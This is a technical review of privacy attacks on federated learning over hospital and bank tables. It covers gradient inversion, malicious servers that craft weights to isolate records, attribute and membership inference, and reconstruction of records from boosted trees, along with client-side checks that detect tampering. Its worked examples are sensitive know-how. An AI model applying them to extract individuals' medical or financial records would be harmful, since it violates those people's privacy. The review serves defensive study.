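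The result is weaker on the other three datasets. At the same batch size, the attack correctly recovered 78.0% of the quarter of continuous fields it was most confident about on German Credit, 71.2% on Health Heritage and 68.2% on Lawschool Admissions. The same figure for categorical fields was 82.4% on Health Heritage, the only health dataset, and above 93% on the other two. Adult is the only dataset where it was above 93% for both types.

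The attempts may agree because the gradient reveals a particular person's value, or because nearly everyone in the batch has the same value and every attempt fills it in for every row. In the second case the attacker is usually right but has learned little about anyone. This could easily happen with Adult, where about 92% of people have no capital gain and about 95% have no capital loss. Writing zero in both columns for everyone would be right about as often as TabLeak's most confident continuous fields. Those two columns make up a third of the continuous fields, more than enough to fill the most confident quarter.

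The entropy formula may add to the problem for categorical fields, because it divides by the logarithm of the number of categories. When three of four attempts agree, the entropy is 0.81 for a field with two categories but only 0.15 for one with 40. This favours fields such as country of origin in Adult, which has about 40 values and is "United States" for about nine people in ten.

Vero and colleagues' appendix gives the accuracy for the quarters of fields reconstructed with the most and least confidence, for each dataset and batch size. It does not report which fields those quarters contain, how common the recovered values were, or how accurate guessing would have been on the same fields. A test restricted to rare values would be most useful, because a rare diagnosis is harder to guess and more damaging to reveal.

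The doubt matters much less for small batches. At a batch size of eight on Adult, the attack recovered even the least confident quarter of categorical fields correctly 96.0% of the time, more often than common values alone could explain. Entropy also gives the attacker some idea of which batches were recovered accurately. Among batches of 32, lower average entropy tended to go with higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.55 for categorical fields (−1 would mean that lower entropy always went with higher accuracy).

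Vero and colleagues used the entropy result to estimate the scale of a possible breach. They supposed that all of the roughly 260 million US adults had accounts at banks that train a model together. They concluded that an attack would leak, with high confidence, the information of at least a quarter of them, or 65 million people, making it the sixth-largest financial data breach in history.

But the quarter is a share of fields, and they applied it to a count of people. If the confident fields were spread evenly, each of the 260 million people would have three or four of 14 fields exposed, possibly including the fact that they had no capital gains. If the fields were concentrated in certain records, fewer people would lose much more. The experiments do not show which case is closer to the truth, so they do not support the figure of 65 million. The scenario also assumes about two million batches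 of 128, each with its own gradient from an untrained network, but the network would be training throughout, which makes TabLeak less accurate.

### What later attacks have added

Since TabLeak, researchers have made more progress on exact recovery than on better guessing. An exact attack avoids the problem of plausible but wrong rows, because the attacker can check each row against the gradient. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi run each candidate row from their division method through the model and, for each possible label, compute the bias gradients at the neurons that produced the row. A real record with its true label reproduces the client's bias gradients, while a blend of several people's records does not match them with any label. TabLeak's entropy, by contrast, only gives the attacker a degree of confidence.

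Their one tabular test used HARUS, a collection of smartphone motion readings. The attack recovered every record in a batch of 64, but only 47.5% of records in batches of 128 and 11.5% in batches of 256. These are percentages of complete records, so they can't be compared with TabLeak's percentages of fields. The first layer had 1,000 neurons, ten times as many as in TabLeak's main tests, and a wider layer gives an attacker more chances to isolate a record. HARUS also has no categorical fields such as diagnosis or occupation, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on a typical bank or hospital table.

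In this type of attack, a neuron can single out a record only if the record lies at the edge of the batch, where a flat boundary can separate it from all the others. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) proves that this limits how many records an attack can isolate, and the limit is tightest for tables with few columns. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi relax the limit by subtracting recovered records, which brings records from the middle of the batch to the edge.

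Narrow tables are also a problem for *SPEAR*, which needs more columns than there are records in a batch. Lawschool Admissions has 39 columns after one-hot encoding, so *SPEAR* could not recover a batch of 64 records from it. A 2025 successor extended exact recovery to larger batches, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put its limit at about 65 records for a first layer of 1,000 neurons.

Osterberg Nilsson and colleagues tested honest-but-curious attacks on models that predict categories and models that predict amounts, using MIMIC-IV hospital records and several benchmark datasets. Clients were most exposed when they used small batches or when their updates covered few distinct records. Larger batches and heavier aggregation reduced what the attacks recovered but did not stop the leakage.

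## What can a server learn if it alters the model it sends out?

An honest-but-curious operator can learn only what an update happens to reveal, but a malicious one can choose the weights at which each client computes its gradient so that particular records' contributions to the gradient don't mix with the rest. This is easy to do if clients train on whatever model they receive.

Suppose the operator wants the records of heart failure patients from the hospital table in the first section. The operator picks one neuron in the first layer, sets its weight for the heart failure column to 1 and its other weights to 0, and sets its bias to −0.5. The neuron then computes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for a patient with heart failure and −0.5 for everyone else. The ReLU turns −0.5 into zero, so only heart failure patients contribute to this neuron's gradient. If the batch has only one of them, dividing the weight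 gradient by the bias gradient gives her whole record, whether the batch has 30 other patients or 3,000.

Some published attacks also target particular records. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) analyses one in which the operator describes the pictures it wants, such as human faces, and then trains the model so that matching pictures dominate the gradient.

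### Drawing boundaries through the records

Other attacks try to recover everyone's records. *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* introduced "trap weights", random weights whose negative values are larger in magnitude than their positive ones. A neuron with these weights stays off for most records, which makes it more likely that only one record switches it on. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 1,000 of these neurons recover about half of a batch of 100 records, and the share falls as batches grow.

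*Cutting Through Privacy* used a search instead of relying on chance. Suppose each patient is a point on a sheet of paper, with age increasing to the right and days in hospital increasing upwards. A neuron's weights and bias define a straight line across the sheet, and the neuron responds only to patients on one side of it. The weights set the line's direction and the bias sets its position. If the operator gives every neuron the same weights but different biases, the lines are parallel and divide the sheet into strips. Two neighbouring neurons then respond to the same patients, except for those in the strip between their lines, so subtracting one neuron's gradient from the other's leaves only the contribution of the patients in that strip.

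For example, suppose two neurons both have weights (1, 1), with biases of −1 and 0. The 62-year-old who stayed nine days has inputs (0.8, 1.0) and activates both. A 44-year-old who stayed seven days has inputs (−0.4, 0.5) and activates only the second. Suppose their bias gradients are −0.9 and 0.2.

| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Second neuron (both patients) | (−0.80, −0.80) | −0.7 |
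| First neuron (62-year-old only) | (−0.72, −0.90) | −0.9 |
| Difference | (−0.08, 0.10) | 0.2 |

Dividing (−0.08, 0.10) by 0.2 gives (−0.4, 0.5), the younger patient's record. The subtraction works only if the older patient contributes equally to both neurons. The operator therefore also sets the later layers, so that it can correct for any difference in how they pass on the two neurons' signals.

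With more columns, the lines become flat boundaries, but the method is the same. In each round, the operator draws more boundaries inside the strips that contain someone's record. On HARUS, the smartphone motion data, this recovered practically all of 4,096 records in 50 rounds, while trap weights recovered about 2%.

The operator can tell that a strip is occupied but not how many people are in it, so the attack keeps dividing every occupied strip until it is narrower than a threshold chosen in advance. A threshold that is too wide can leave two people in one strip, in which case the operator recovers a blend of their records, while one that is too narrow wastes rounds on people the operator has already isolated. The right threshold depends on the distance between the two closest records, which the operator does not know.

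### Certifying that a recovered record is real

Diana and colleagues solved this problem with an algebraic test. Between rounds, the operator draws new random weights for the model's last layer, which changes the model's predictions and therefore how much each patient contributes to the gradient.

On the sheet of paper, the difference between two neighbouring neurons' weight gradients is an arrow from the origin. If the strip holds one patient, the arrow is a multiple of her record, so it may change length or flip when the last layer changes, but it stays on the same line. If the strip holds two patients, the arrow mixes their records in proportions that vary from round to round, so its direction changes.

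In the full test, the operator divides an occupied strip with at least one new boundary and computes an arrow for each piece. If each piece holds at most one patient, scaling and adding the new arrows can reproduce the old one. If any piece holds two or more, this fails with probability 1. When the test succeeds, each patient in the strip has one non-zero arrow, and dividing that arrow by its bias difference gives the patient's record.

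The operator then looks for the outcome that would have produced that patient's gradient. Unlike the label rules described earlier, this also works for models that predict amounts, so it would expose the size of an insurance claim along with the policyholder's record.

The proof assumes that no record in a strip can be built by scaling and adding the others. Two patients with identical fields break this assumption, and no boundary can separate them. The operator would still recover their fields, but would count them as one person and could get the outcome wrong. The assumption also fails when a strip holds more people than the table has columns, which is most likely when the table has few columns.

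### What the attack recovered

Diana and colleagues took the records of 2,048 people in California from ACS Income, a US census dataset, and simulated a client training a model to predict their incomes. The network had 1,000 neurons in its first layer and 100 in its second. In each round, the client sent a single FedSGD gradient computed on all its records. The operator could change the weights but not the network's structure, and knew only the possible range of each field.

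Diana and colleagues recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds and certified them by round 12, with no false records at any point. The attack from *Cutting Through Privacy* took 20 rounds in its most favourable setting, where the operator already knows how close the two nearest records are.

The earlier attack was ahead of the newer one at first. After four rounds it had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records, but also about 430 false ones that the operator could not tell apart from the correct ones. When the threshold was too wide, about 8% of its results remained false however many rounds it ran. On a dataset of house sales, where records lie closer together, it recovered at most 1,000 correct records and about 420 false ones, while the newer attack recovered every record.

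The certificate covers a whole record and is backed by a proof, so it is much stronger evidence than the entropy score that Vero and colleagues use in TabLeak, whose 30 runs can agree on a wrong value. But TabLeak needs only one gradient from an unaltered model, while the new attack needs about a dozen rounds of altered models, and each altered model leaves evidence on the client's computer.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered certified records in one round. They adjust the first layer's biases to control how many records activate each neuron, which lets them keep isolating new records as they subtract those already found. They recovered HARUS batches of up to 512 in full, compared with 64 when they left the model unaltered. For that result, the operator needs a batch of similar data to set the biases. A second version needs no such data and recovered 98% of a batch of 300 in their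 tests.

### Where the attack weakens

Diana and colleagues' attack has only been shown on fully connected networks. It also relies on the client using the same records in every round, because it compares gradients from one round to the next. This makes hospitals and banks easier targets than phones.

Rounding errors matter too, because the operator subtracts numbers that are nearly equal. Diana and colleagues used double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits, whereas neural network training usually uses 32 or fewer. Even so, rounding errors prevented them from recovering the whole HARUS dataset.

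FedAvg is a bigger problem for the attack because a client's weights change with every local step, so the boundaries drift during training. The appendix reports test results on 1,024 income records after 30 rounds of attack. Each table cell gives the number of correct records, then the number of false ones.

| Passes through the data per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
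| 1 | 560 / 18 | 803 / 47 | 804 / 182 |
| 2 | 419 / 20 | 647 / 57 | 863 / 116 |
| 3 | 324 / 29 | 521 / 68 | 761 / 136 |
| 5 | 259 / 27 | 403 / 68 | 547 / 138 |

With five passes and batches of 128, the client took 40 local steps per round, and the attack still recovered a quarter of its records. But in every setting some false records passed the test, making up 3% to 20% of the results, so passing it no longer proves that a record is real. The experiment also used a low learning rate of 0.0001, which limits the drift. *Cutting Through Privacy* points out that the server often sets the learning rate, so a malicious operator may be able to choose a low one.

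Diana and colleagues did not test the attack systematically against privacy protections such as added noise.

### Who would run a dishonest server?

The researchers ran all of these attacks in simulation, so the results show what a dishonest operator could do but not how likely operators are to try.

A regulated body that runs the server has little reason to alter the model to extract records, because it would risk its reputation and possibly its licence. A financial supervisor may be able to demand the records anyway. An outside vendor has less to lose. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) notes that consortia of banks or hospitals often outsource the server to a third party with no long-term stake in the model. The paper raises the concern that the vendor might leave out some clients' updates to save computing costs, or sabotage them to favour a rival institution.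 These are motives for spoiling the model rather than stealing records. A competitor that hosts the server has a clearer motive to steal, because an insurer could use a rival's claims records to identify the rival's most profitable customers.

Even if the operator is honest, an intruder could alter the model. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, point out that a temporary breach of the server would be enough. Anyone able to intercept and change messages between client and server could also mount the attack. A brief intrusion suits a single-round attack better than one that needs a dozen rounds.

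### How clients can check the model they receive

Many early attacks added a layer to the model, which is easy to detect because clients agree on the model's structure beforehand. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) notes that standard software either reports an error or ignores the extra layer when it loads the weights.

Altered weights are harder to spot, but Diana and colleagues did not try to hide theirs, because they assumed that clients do not check. In their experiments, all 1,000 neurons in the first layer had identical weights, which training would almost never produce. In the first round, the biases were also evenly spaced.

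Carletti and colleagues designed checks for patterns like these. A client measures how much the neurons' weights differ, then checks whether they are multiples or combinations of a few basic patterns and whether the biases are sorted or evenly spaced. Models altered in this way should fail all the tests. However, an operator could alter only some of the neurons and leave the rest looking normal, though the attack would then take more rounds. Clients would then have to compare neurons in pairs to look for weights that are multiples of each other.

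Clients can also check how the model behaves. Carletti and colleagues have each client keep its model from the previous round and compare it with the new one on the client's own records, looking for sudden jumps in the loss or a collapse in the size of the gradients. The full set of checks caught every altered model in tests of four attacks across 22 simulated configurations. It raised almost no false alarms in most configurations, but the false alarm rate reached 34% and 24% in two of the ten-client simulations, which are closest to a hospital consortium. Looser thresholds still caught nearly every attack and cut these rates to about 4%, which would mean about eight false alarms per client over 200 rounds. All the tests used images, so the right thresholds for hospital or bank tables are unknown.

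Wang and Li argue that attacks by malicious servers cannot be both effective and hard to detect, and that they pose no serious threat in practice. They propose a check that takes less than a second, in which the client trains briefly on 128 of its records and looks for abnormal changes in the weights. They also argue that FedAvg's local steps overwrite an operator's changes, but they are discussing attacks that learn the altered weights by training. The FedAvg results above suggest that this argument does not hold for every attack. Their argument about detection is stronger, but detection only helps clients that run the checks.

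*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* presents detecting an altered model as more difficult. A client that sees two successive versions of the model cannot tell whether honest training produced the change, because it does not know what the other clients contributed.

Clients can avoid this problem by verifying the server's arithmetic. *EIFL* (2026) proposes a cryptographic scheme that lets them confirm that the combined result is the sum of their updates, and a dishonest server has only a negligible chance of getting a false sum accepted. If every client verifies every round, the operator cannot send altered weights undetected once training has begun. The clients would also have to agree on the starting weights among themselves, since these are not a sum of updates and the scheme cannot verify them.

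Qin and colleagues consider such cryptography too slow for large models and propose a check that takes less computation. In each round, one secretly chosen client trains its update to respond to a private trigger, then tests whether the combined model responds to it. In simulations of 100 rounds, this had a 99.99% chance of catching a server that left out updates. But only one client checks in each round, so an altered model sent to another client could go unnoticed until that client's turn. The triggers were also small patches in images, so tabular data would need a different kind.

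A simpler check is for clients to confirm that they all received the same model. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) showed that a server can expose one client's update by sending different models to different clients, even when a cryptographic protocol is meant to reveal only the sum of all updates. In these protocols, clients hide their updates under random numbers that cancel out when the server adds everything up. *Flamingo* (2023) proposes that each client mix a hash, or digital fingerprint, of its model into those random numbers. If the models differ, the numbers do not cancel and the server learns nothing useful. This stops the server from singling out one hospital, but not from sending the same altered model to all of them.

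## Can a server infer one sensitive field, or a person's presence, without rebuilding the record?

An attacker who already knows most of a person's record can use attribute inference to work out a missing field from the others, or membership inference to work out whether the record was in the training data. Both attacks need less information from an update than gradient inversion, which reconstructs the record.

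### Filling in one missing field

Suppose several insurers train a model together to predict medical charges, and the server's operator knows every field in one customer's record except whether she smokes. The operator can run her record through the model her insurer sent back, once as a smoker and once as a non-smoker. If the model predicts charges of $31,000 for a smoker and $9,000 for a non-smoker, and her actual charges were $27,000, she probably smokes.

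In general, the attacker picks

ŝ = the s that minimises L(w; x, s, y)

where L is the loss, w the model's weights, x the known fields, s the missing one and y the outcome.

Earlier attacks on federated learning used gradient matching instead, searching for the missing values of all the client's customers at once. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as *No More Guessing*, tested this on a model that predicts people's incomes. Once the client held more than 256 records, the attack inferred gender no better than a coin toss. Running each person through the model avoids this problem because the attacker doesn't have to separate one customer's contribution from the others'.

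### A guaranteed minimum accuracy

Diana and colleagues proved how well this attack must do in one simple case, a linear regression that minimises squared error, with a missing field that is either yes or no:

accuracy ≥ 1 − 4E / wₛ²

E is the model's mean squared error on the client's records. wₛ is the model's weight on the missing field, which is how far the prediction moves when that field changes from no to yes. If E is 0.04 and wₛ is 1, the attacker infers the field correctly for at least 1 − 0.16 = 84% of people.

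The two predictions for a person are 1 apart, so the attacker chooses wrongly only if the prediction for the true value is off by at least 0.5, which is a squared error of at least 0.25. The average squared error is 0.04, so the squared errors for 100 people add up to 100 × 0.04 = 4. At most 4 / 0.25 = 16 people can have errors that large, so the attacker gets at least 84 right.

This is a worst case, in which all of the model's error falls on those 16 people. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same mean square, the attacker would get more than 99% right. But the guarantee is useless for a field that has little effect on the outcome. If the field's weight is 0.5 instead of 1, the guaranteed accuracy drops to 36%, which is worse than guessing.

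The formula also shows that the attacker does better with a model that closely fits the client's own records than with the joint model, which is a compromise between all the clients. An honest-but-curious operator can use the last model the client returned, and if the model is linear, it can sometimes calculate the client's best-fitting model exactly. A malicious operator can go further by sending back an adjusted copy of the client's own model instead of the joint one, so that the client keeps training alone and fits its own records more and more closely.

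Checks for duplicated weights or evenly spaced biases would probably miss this, because the weights come from ordinary training. But the client would receive a different model from everyone else, so clients could catch this by comparing their models.

### Smoking and gender

Diana and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which the proof does not cover. The clients trained with FedAvg for 100 rounds, making one pass through their data per round in batches of 32. The table gives the percentage of people whose missing field the attacker inferred correctly.

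| Data and missing field | Clients | Curious operator, gradient attack | Curious operator, new attack | Malicious operator, new attack, 50 extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance charges, smoking | 2 | 87.3 | 95.9 | 96.8 |
| Incomes in Louisiana, gender | 10 | 60.4 | 75.3 | 94.3 |
| Incomes across the US, gender | 51 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 78.1 |

The insurance dataset has 1,339 records with age, gender, body mass index (BMI), number of children, smoking status and region. About 80% of the people in it do not smoke, so an attacker who always guessed "non-smoker" would be right about 80% of the time. Diana and colleagues do not report this baseline, but their attack beats it by about 16 points. Even if all its mistakes were about smokers, it would have identified about four in five of them.

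The Louisiana result depends heavily on how the researchers divided the data. They gave half of the clients mostly high-earning men and low-earning women, and the other half the reverse. At the setting used for the table, about 90% of each client's records fit its pattern. Anyone who knew a client's pattern could infer a person's gender correctly about 90% of the time just from whether that person earned more than the median. The 94.3% is only slightly better than that, and the 75.3% is worse.

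The national test has no built-in pattern of this kind, because each client holds a random sample from one state or Puerto Rico. In that test, a curious operator did little better than chance, but a malicious one reached 78.1%. This is better evidence that a client's model can reveal facts about individuals, though only after the operator has interfered with training.

Clients with fewer records were more exposed in the national test, because a model can fit a small dataset more closely. In the Louisiana test, the attack's accuracy also rose as the clients became less alike. But splitting the data to make clients differ also strengthened the link between gender and income at each client, so it is unclear how much of this increase would apply to a hospital that simply has unusual patients.

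Extra local training does not offer much protection against this kind of inference. When each Louisiana client made five passes through its data per round instead of one, the curious operator's gradient attack became no better than guessing, but the new attack did about as well as before.

The attack seems to work less well when the model predicts a category. In preliminary tests, Diana and colleagues found that a model predicting high or low income gave men a higher probability of high income, regardless of their other fields. The attacker therefore labelled every high earner a man and every low earner a woman, and learned nothing specific to any individual. The attack could fail in the same way on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default.

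### Does the attacker need the model at all?

Someone who knows a customer's age, BMI and medical charges might be able to guess that she smokes without seeing an update. According to the review *Anonymization*, Fredrikson and colleagues first studied attribute inference on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and asked whether it could reveal a patient's genetic marker. McSherry soon replied that the model may not have leaked anything about the individual, because the dose and the marker are correlated and the attacker already knew the dose.

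In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested attacks that infer a sensitive field in census records and Texas hospital data. They compared imputation, which predicts the missing field from the known ones without using the model, with attacks that query the model. Imputation beat three of the attacks, and the best attack only roughly matched it. They found attacks that examine a model's internal workings more concerning, and the operator of a federated server can carry these out.

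Diana and colleagues do not make this comparison, but imputation may well account for most of the smoking result. Their attack still correctly inferred whether 94.2% of one client's customers smoked when the clients added noise designed to limit any one person's influence on the model. If no single record can change the model much, the accuracy must come mainly from the general link between smoking and charges, and the attack would work about as well on people whose records were never in the training data.

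*A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* concludes that inferring a sensitive field is not in itself a privacy violation, because the inference may work even on someone whose record was left out of training. A customer whose premium goes up as a result may not care about the distinction, but it is misleading to count her case as a leak from the update if leaving out her record would not have protected her. A fair test would compare the attack's accuracy on people in the training data with its accuracy on similar people outside it.

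*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) reports that targeted attacks can make highly accurate predictions from models trained on tables, and argues that researchers have underestimated this leakage.

### Who would know everything else?

These experiments give the attacker the exact outcome and every field but one. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that studies of attribute inference typically make this assumption. By the formula above, the guaranteed accuracy depends heavily on it. Suppose the attacker also doesn't know a customer's BMI, a scaled column with a weight of 0.3. Filling in the average for everyone raises the mean squared error by 0.3² = 0.09, from 0.04 to 0.13, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy from 84% to 48%.

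People who know nearly all of a record usually know the rest. An insurer that has a customer's BMI and charges has probably also asked whether she smokes. The more plausible attackers know a lot about someone but lack one important fact. A bank may know a customer's income, job and debts, but not that he missed payments at another bank. An employer that runs a health plan may know a worker's age, salary and dependants, and perhaps what the plan paid, but not the diagnosis. Data brokers could supply some of the missing information.

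Any of these parties would also need access to the updates, so the most obvious candidate is a consortium member that hosts the server, especially if it shares customers with the other members.

### Finding out whether someone is in the data

Models usually fit the records they were trained on better than new ones, and membership inference exploits this difference. In the simplest version, the attacker runs a person's record through the model and concludes that it was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold. For example, if a model gives one readmitted patient a 95% chance of readmission but gives similar patients about 60%, her record was probably in the training data.

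Being in a dataset can reveal a sensitive trait that everyone in it shares. All the patients in the atomCAT consortium's training data had anal cancer, so confirming that someone was among them would confirm the diagnosis. A lender might train a model only on borrowers who defaulted, to predict how much of the debt it will recover, and presence in that dataset would reveal a default. Presence in the training data of a fraud model that covers all of a bank's customers would reveal only that the person has an account there. The review *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* makes the same point about medical status and notes similar concerns in finance.

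An attacker normally needs a person's record to test whether it was in the training data. Someone who holds a cancer patient's tumour measurements already knows that she has cancer. The attack reveals a diagnosis only if the fields the attacker already has do not, as might happen with a genetic profile uploaded to a family history website. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not necessarily a privacy risk, and that it would be much more worrying if it worked with far less information about the person. In its test, a model of health records did not reveal membership to a statistically significant degree.

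Two variants of membership inference fit hospitals and banks better than the standard test. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) covers attackers who try to learn whether a person with records at several institutions is in the data, without having any of the exact records. *Source Inference Attacks* (2023) covers attackers who try to identify which client holds a record. If hospitals train a COVID-19 model together, an ordinary membership test shows only that someone took a COVID-19 test. Identifying the hospital could expose that person to discrimination if the hospital is in a high-risk area.

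### How accurate are membership tests on tables?

The standard federated test uses Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr found in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) that a server operator who only watched the updates correctly judged whether a record was in the training data 66.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Interfering with training raised the operator's accuracy to 71.7%. A client who only watched was right 62.4% of the time.

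More recent attacks are more accurate. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, reached 89.7% accuracy on Texas100 with malicious clients that send manipulated updates, compared with 64.3% for an attacker who only watches. The 89.7% figure assumes the attacker can see every client's update. With only the malicious clients' own updates, accuracy was 84.3%. Both figures come from the best round of each attack, and a real attacker would not know which round that was.

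In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public test in which outside teams attacked federated models trained on tables of genetic data. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that scored highest on models without added noise. The models predicted the colour of soybean seeds from 125,767 gene variants. The attacker, a server operator working with one of the four clients, had to decide which client, if any, had trained on each of 73 records.

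Bertoli combined seven attacks into one and got 53.4% right, compared with about 26% for random answers and 30.1% for the next best entry. The score fell to 38.4% with light noise and 24.7% with heavy noise. In a separate test without noise, on the colluding client's model, the attack identified all 13 training records in a set of 116, with at most three false alarms.

The conditions favoured the attacker because each client had few records and a huge number of columns, and trained for 100 passes, so the models overfitted badly. Bertoli warns that the results may not carry over to narrower tables, and most bank and insurance tables are much narrower. *Securing Genomic Data Against Inference Attacks in Federated Learning Environments* (2025) reports a precision of 0.79 on synthetic genomic data (79% of the records the attack labelled as members were members) and an F1 score, which combines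 precision with the share of members found, of 0.87. This result is harder to interpret, because if four in five of the tested records were members, labelling every record as a member would give a precision of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.89.

Even when a test is highly accurate, its positive results are also less reliable if few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 people, 10 of whom are in the training data, with a test that is right 90% of the time for members and non-members alike. It will correctly flag 9 members and wrongly flag 99 non-members, so only one in 12 flagged people is in the data.

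For some people, though, the test may be far more reliable than it is on average. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, which was not specific to federated learning, found near-perfect success against individual patients even when the attack as a whole did little better than guessing.

A malicious server operator may not need overfitting to infer membership. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022) used properties of the ReLU function to tell, after a single training step, whether one image was in a training set of thousands (*Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*). They tested the attack only on images, but neural networks for tables often use ReLU too.

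### Learning about a group

An attacker can also learn about a whole class of people without knowing any of their records. In *Federated Learning for Tabular Data*, the attacker is a malicious client, such as a bank, that wants to know what a rival's borrowers are like. The attack starts once the joint model works reasonably well, and then repeats these steps each round:

1. The attacker trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into artificial customer records, until the joint model classifies those records as borrowers.
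2. The attacker labels some of the artificial records as non-borrowers, adds them to its own training data and trains on the mixture.
3. The honest clients' training has to work harder to tell real borrowers from the false non-borrowers. The joint model therefore picks up more detail about the real ones, which improves the generator.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 5,000 bank customers divided between two clients. Only 1% of the attacker's customers had taken out a personal loan. From its own customers alone, the attacker would have estimated that borrowers' incomes ranged from about 50 to 150 in the dataset's units. After 1,000 rounds, the range in the generated records was about 100 to 200, close to the true range.

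In a second test, with three clients and 10,000 credit card applicants, the attacker had no records of state employees. It estimated that 64% of them had secondary education and 34% higher education, and the true figures were 58% and 39%. But it generated roughly equal numbers of men and women, when only about a quarter of them were men. The attack can recover only fields that help the model make its predictions.

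Unlike attribute or membership inference, this attack does not identify anyone. It harms the bank by exposing commercially valuable information about its customers, and it may harm the customers as a group, since scammers could use the profile to choose targets. The attack is hard to notice because the attacker follows the protocol and the joint model's accuracy stayed above 97%.

The attacker gains most when other clients have kinds of customers that it lacks, which is a common reason to join a consortium. But Wu and colleagues' attacker was one of only two or three clients, so it was learning about the customers of one or two rivals. In a larger consortium, it would probably see an average across many banks, which would reveal less about any one of them.

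## Do decision trees and linear models leak less than neural networks?

Most of the attacks described so far target neural networks, but many models for financial and health tables are boosted decision trees or regressions. Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE*, describe the boosting program XGBoost as widely used for tabular data. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?*, list risk control, credit scoring and clinical diagnosis among the uses of logistic regression in vertical federated learning.

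Decision trees leak a good deal of information to both the server and other clients. A single update from a linear model usually reveals little about a large batch, but a series of updates can reveal much more, as can the model's predictions in vertical federated learning.

### What federated boosting exchanges

A decision tree sorts records through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient is over 60, until each record reaches an end point called a leaf, which holds a number. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. To predict a yes-or-no outcome, the model adds up the numbers from the leaves that a record reaches and converts the total into a probability.

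A tree has no layer of weights to divide by a bias, so the attacks on neural networks do not carry over. But a client building a tree has to compute two numbers for every record, from the current predicted probability p and the outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no):

g = p − y

h = p (1 − p)

The gradient g is the error of the prediction, and the Hessian h measures how quickly g changes as the prediction moves. The program chooses the next test using only the totals of g and h, written G and H, for the records on each side of a candidate test. Federated systems exchange either finished trees or histograms, which list G and H for each bin, or small range of values, of every field.

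*TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) attacked five implementations. Flower and NVFlare are general toolkits for federated learning. The table shows each system without encryption.

| System | What a client sends | What the server sees | What other clients see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower Bagging | A new tree each round | Each client's trees | The same trees, without the senders' names |
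| Flower Cyclic | A new tree when its turn comes | Each client's trees | The same trees |
| FedXGBllr | A full set of trees once, then updates to a small neural network that combines them | Each client's full set | The same sets |
| NVFlare (histogram version) | Histograms | Each client's histograms | The sum of all the histograms |
| FedTree | Histograms | Each client's histograms | The chosen tests, with G and H for all clients together |

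A curious server operator can learn a lot from plain histograms. Before the first tree, the model gives everyone the same probability, called the base score. If that is 0.5, every record has h = 0.25, so dividing a bin's H by 0.25 gives the number of patients in that age band, and G then shows how many of them had the outcome. Xu and colleagues give an example with 256 bins per field. With that many bins, the centres in the atomCAT cancer consortium, which had about 100 patients each, would have many bins holding one patient or none. The first histograms cover each field separately, but later ones cover only patients who passed certain tests, which links the fields.

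Xu and colleagues at Nvidia encrypt the histograms so that the server can add them up without reading them. They did not encrypt whole trees, which they considered "less likely to reveal sensitive information" because the trees become part of the shared model anyway. But Di Gennaro and colleagues showed that a client can reconstruct records from those trees.

### Reading records off a tree

In TimberStrike, the attacker is one of the clients and the server is honest. The attacker follows the protocol and works offline with the trees every client receives, so the other clients have nothing to detect.

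Suppose a hospital's first tree has a leaf for all patients over 60, with H = 2.5 and a leaf value of 0.171. With a base score of 0.5, the attacker can count the patients:

N = H / (0.5 × 0.5) = 2.5 / 0.25 = 10

The leaf value gives G, through the formula that boosting uses to set it:

G = −(leaf value / η) × (H + λ)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is a setting that keeps leaf values small, and all the clients know both. If η is 0.3 and λ is 1, G is −(0.171 / 0.3) × 3.5 = −2. Each patient who had a stroke adds 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to G, and each patient who did not adds 0.5. The number with strokes is therefore

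N × 0.5 − G = 5 + 2 = 7

The attacker now writes down ten rows with an age over 60 and marks seven of them as strokes. Trees usually apply several tests on the way to a leaf, so the attacker starts with limits on several fields in each row.

Later trees narrow the limits. After the first tree, the model gives these ten patients a probability of 0.543. Each stroke patient now adds −0.457 to G, each of the others adds 0.543, and each of the ten adds 0.248 to H. Suppose the second tree has a leaf for patients over 70, with G = −1.37 and H = 0.74. Only these ten patients can reach it, because everyone else is 60 or younger. Dividing 0.74 by 0.248 gives three patients, and G is −1.37 only if all three had strokes. The attacker can mark three of the seven stroke rows as over 70 and the rest of the ten rows as between 60 and 70.

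With hundreds of rows and many leaves, the attacker needs an optimisation program to find the assignment of rows to leaves that best reproduces every G and H. The search can take exponentially long, so Di Gennaro and colleagues stopped it after ten minutes per tree.

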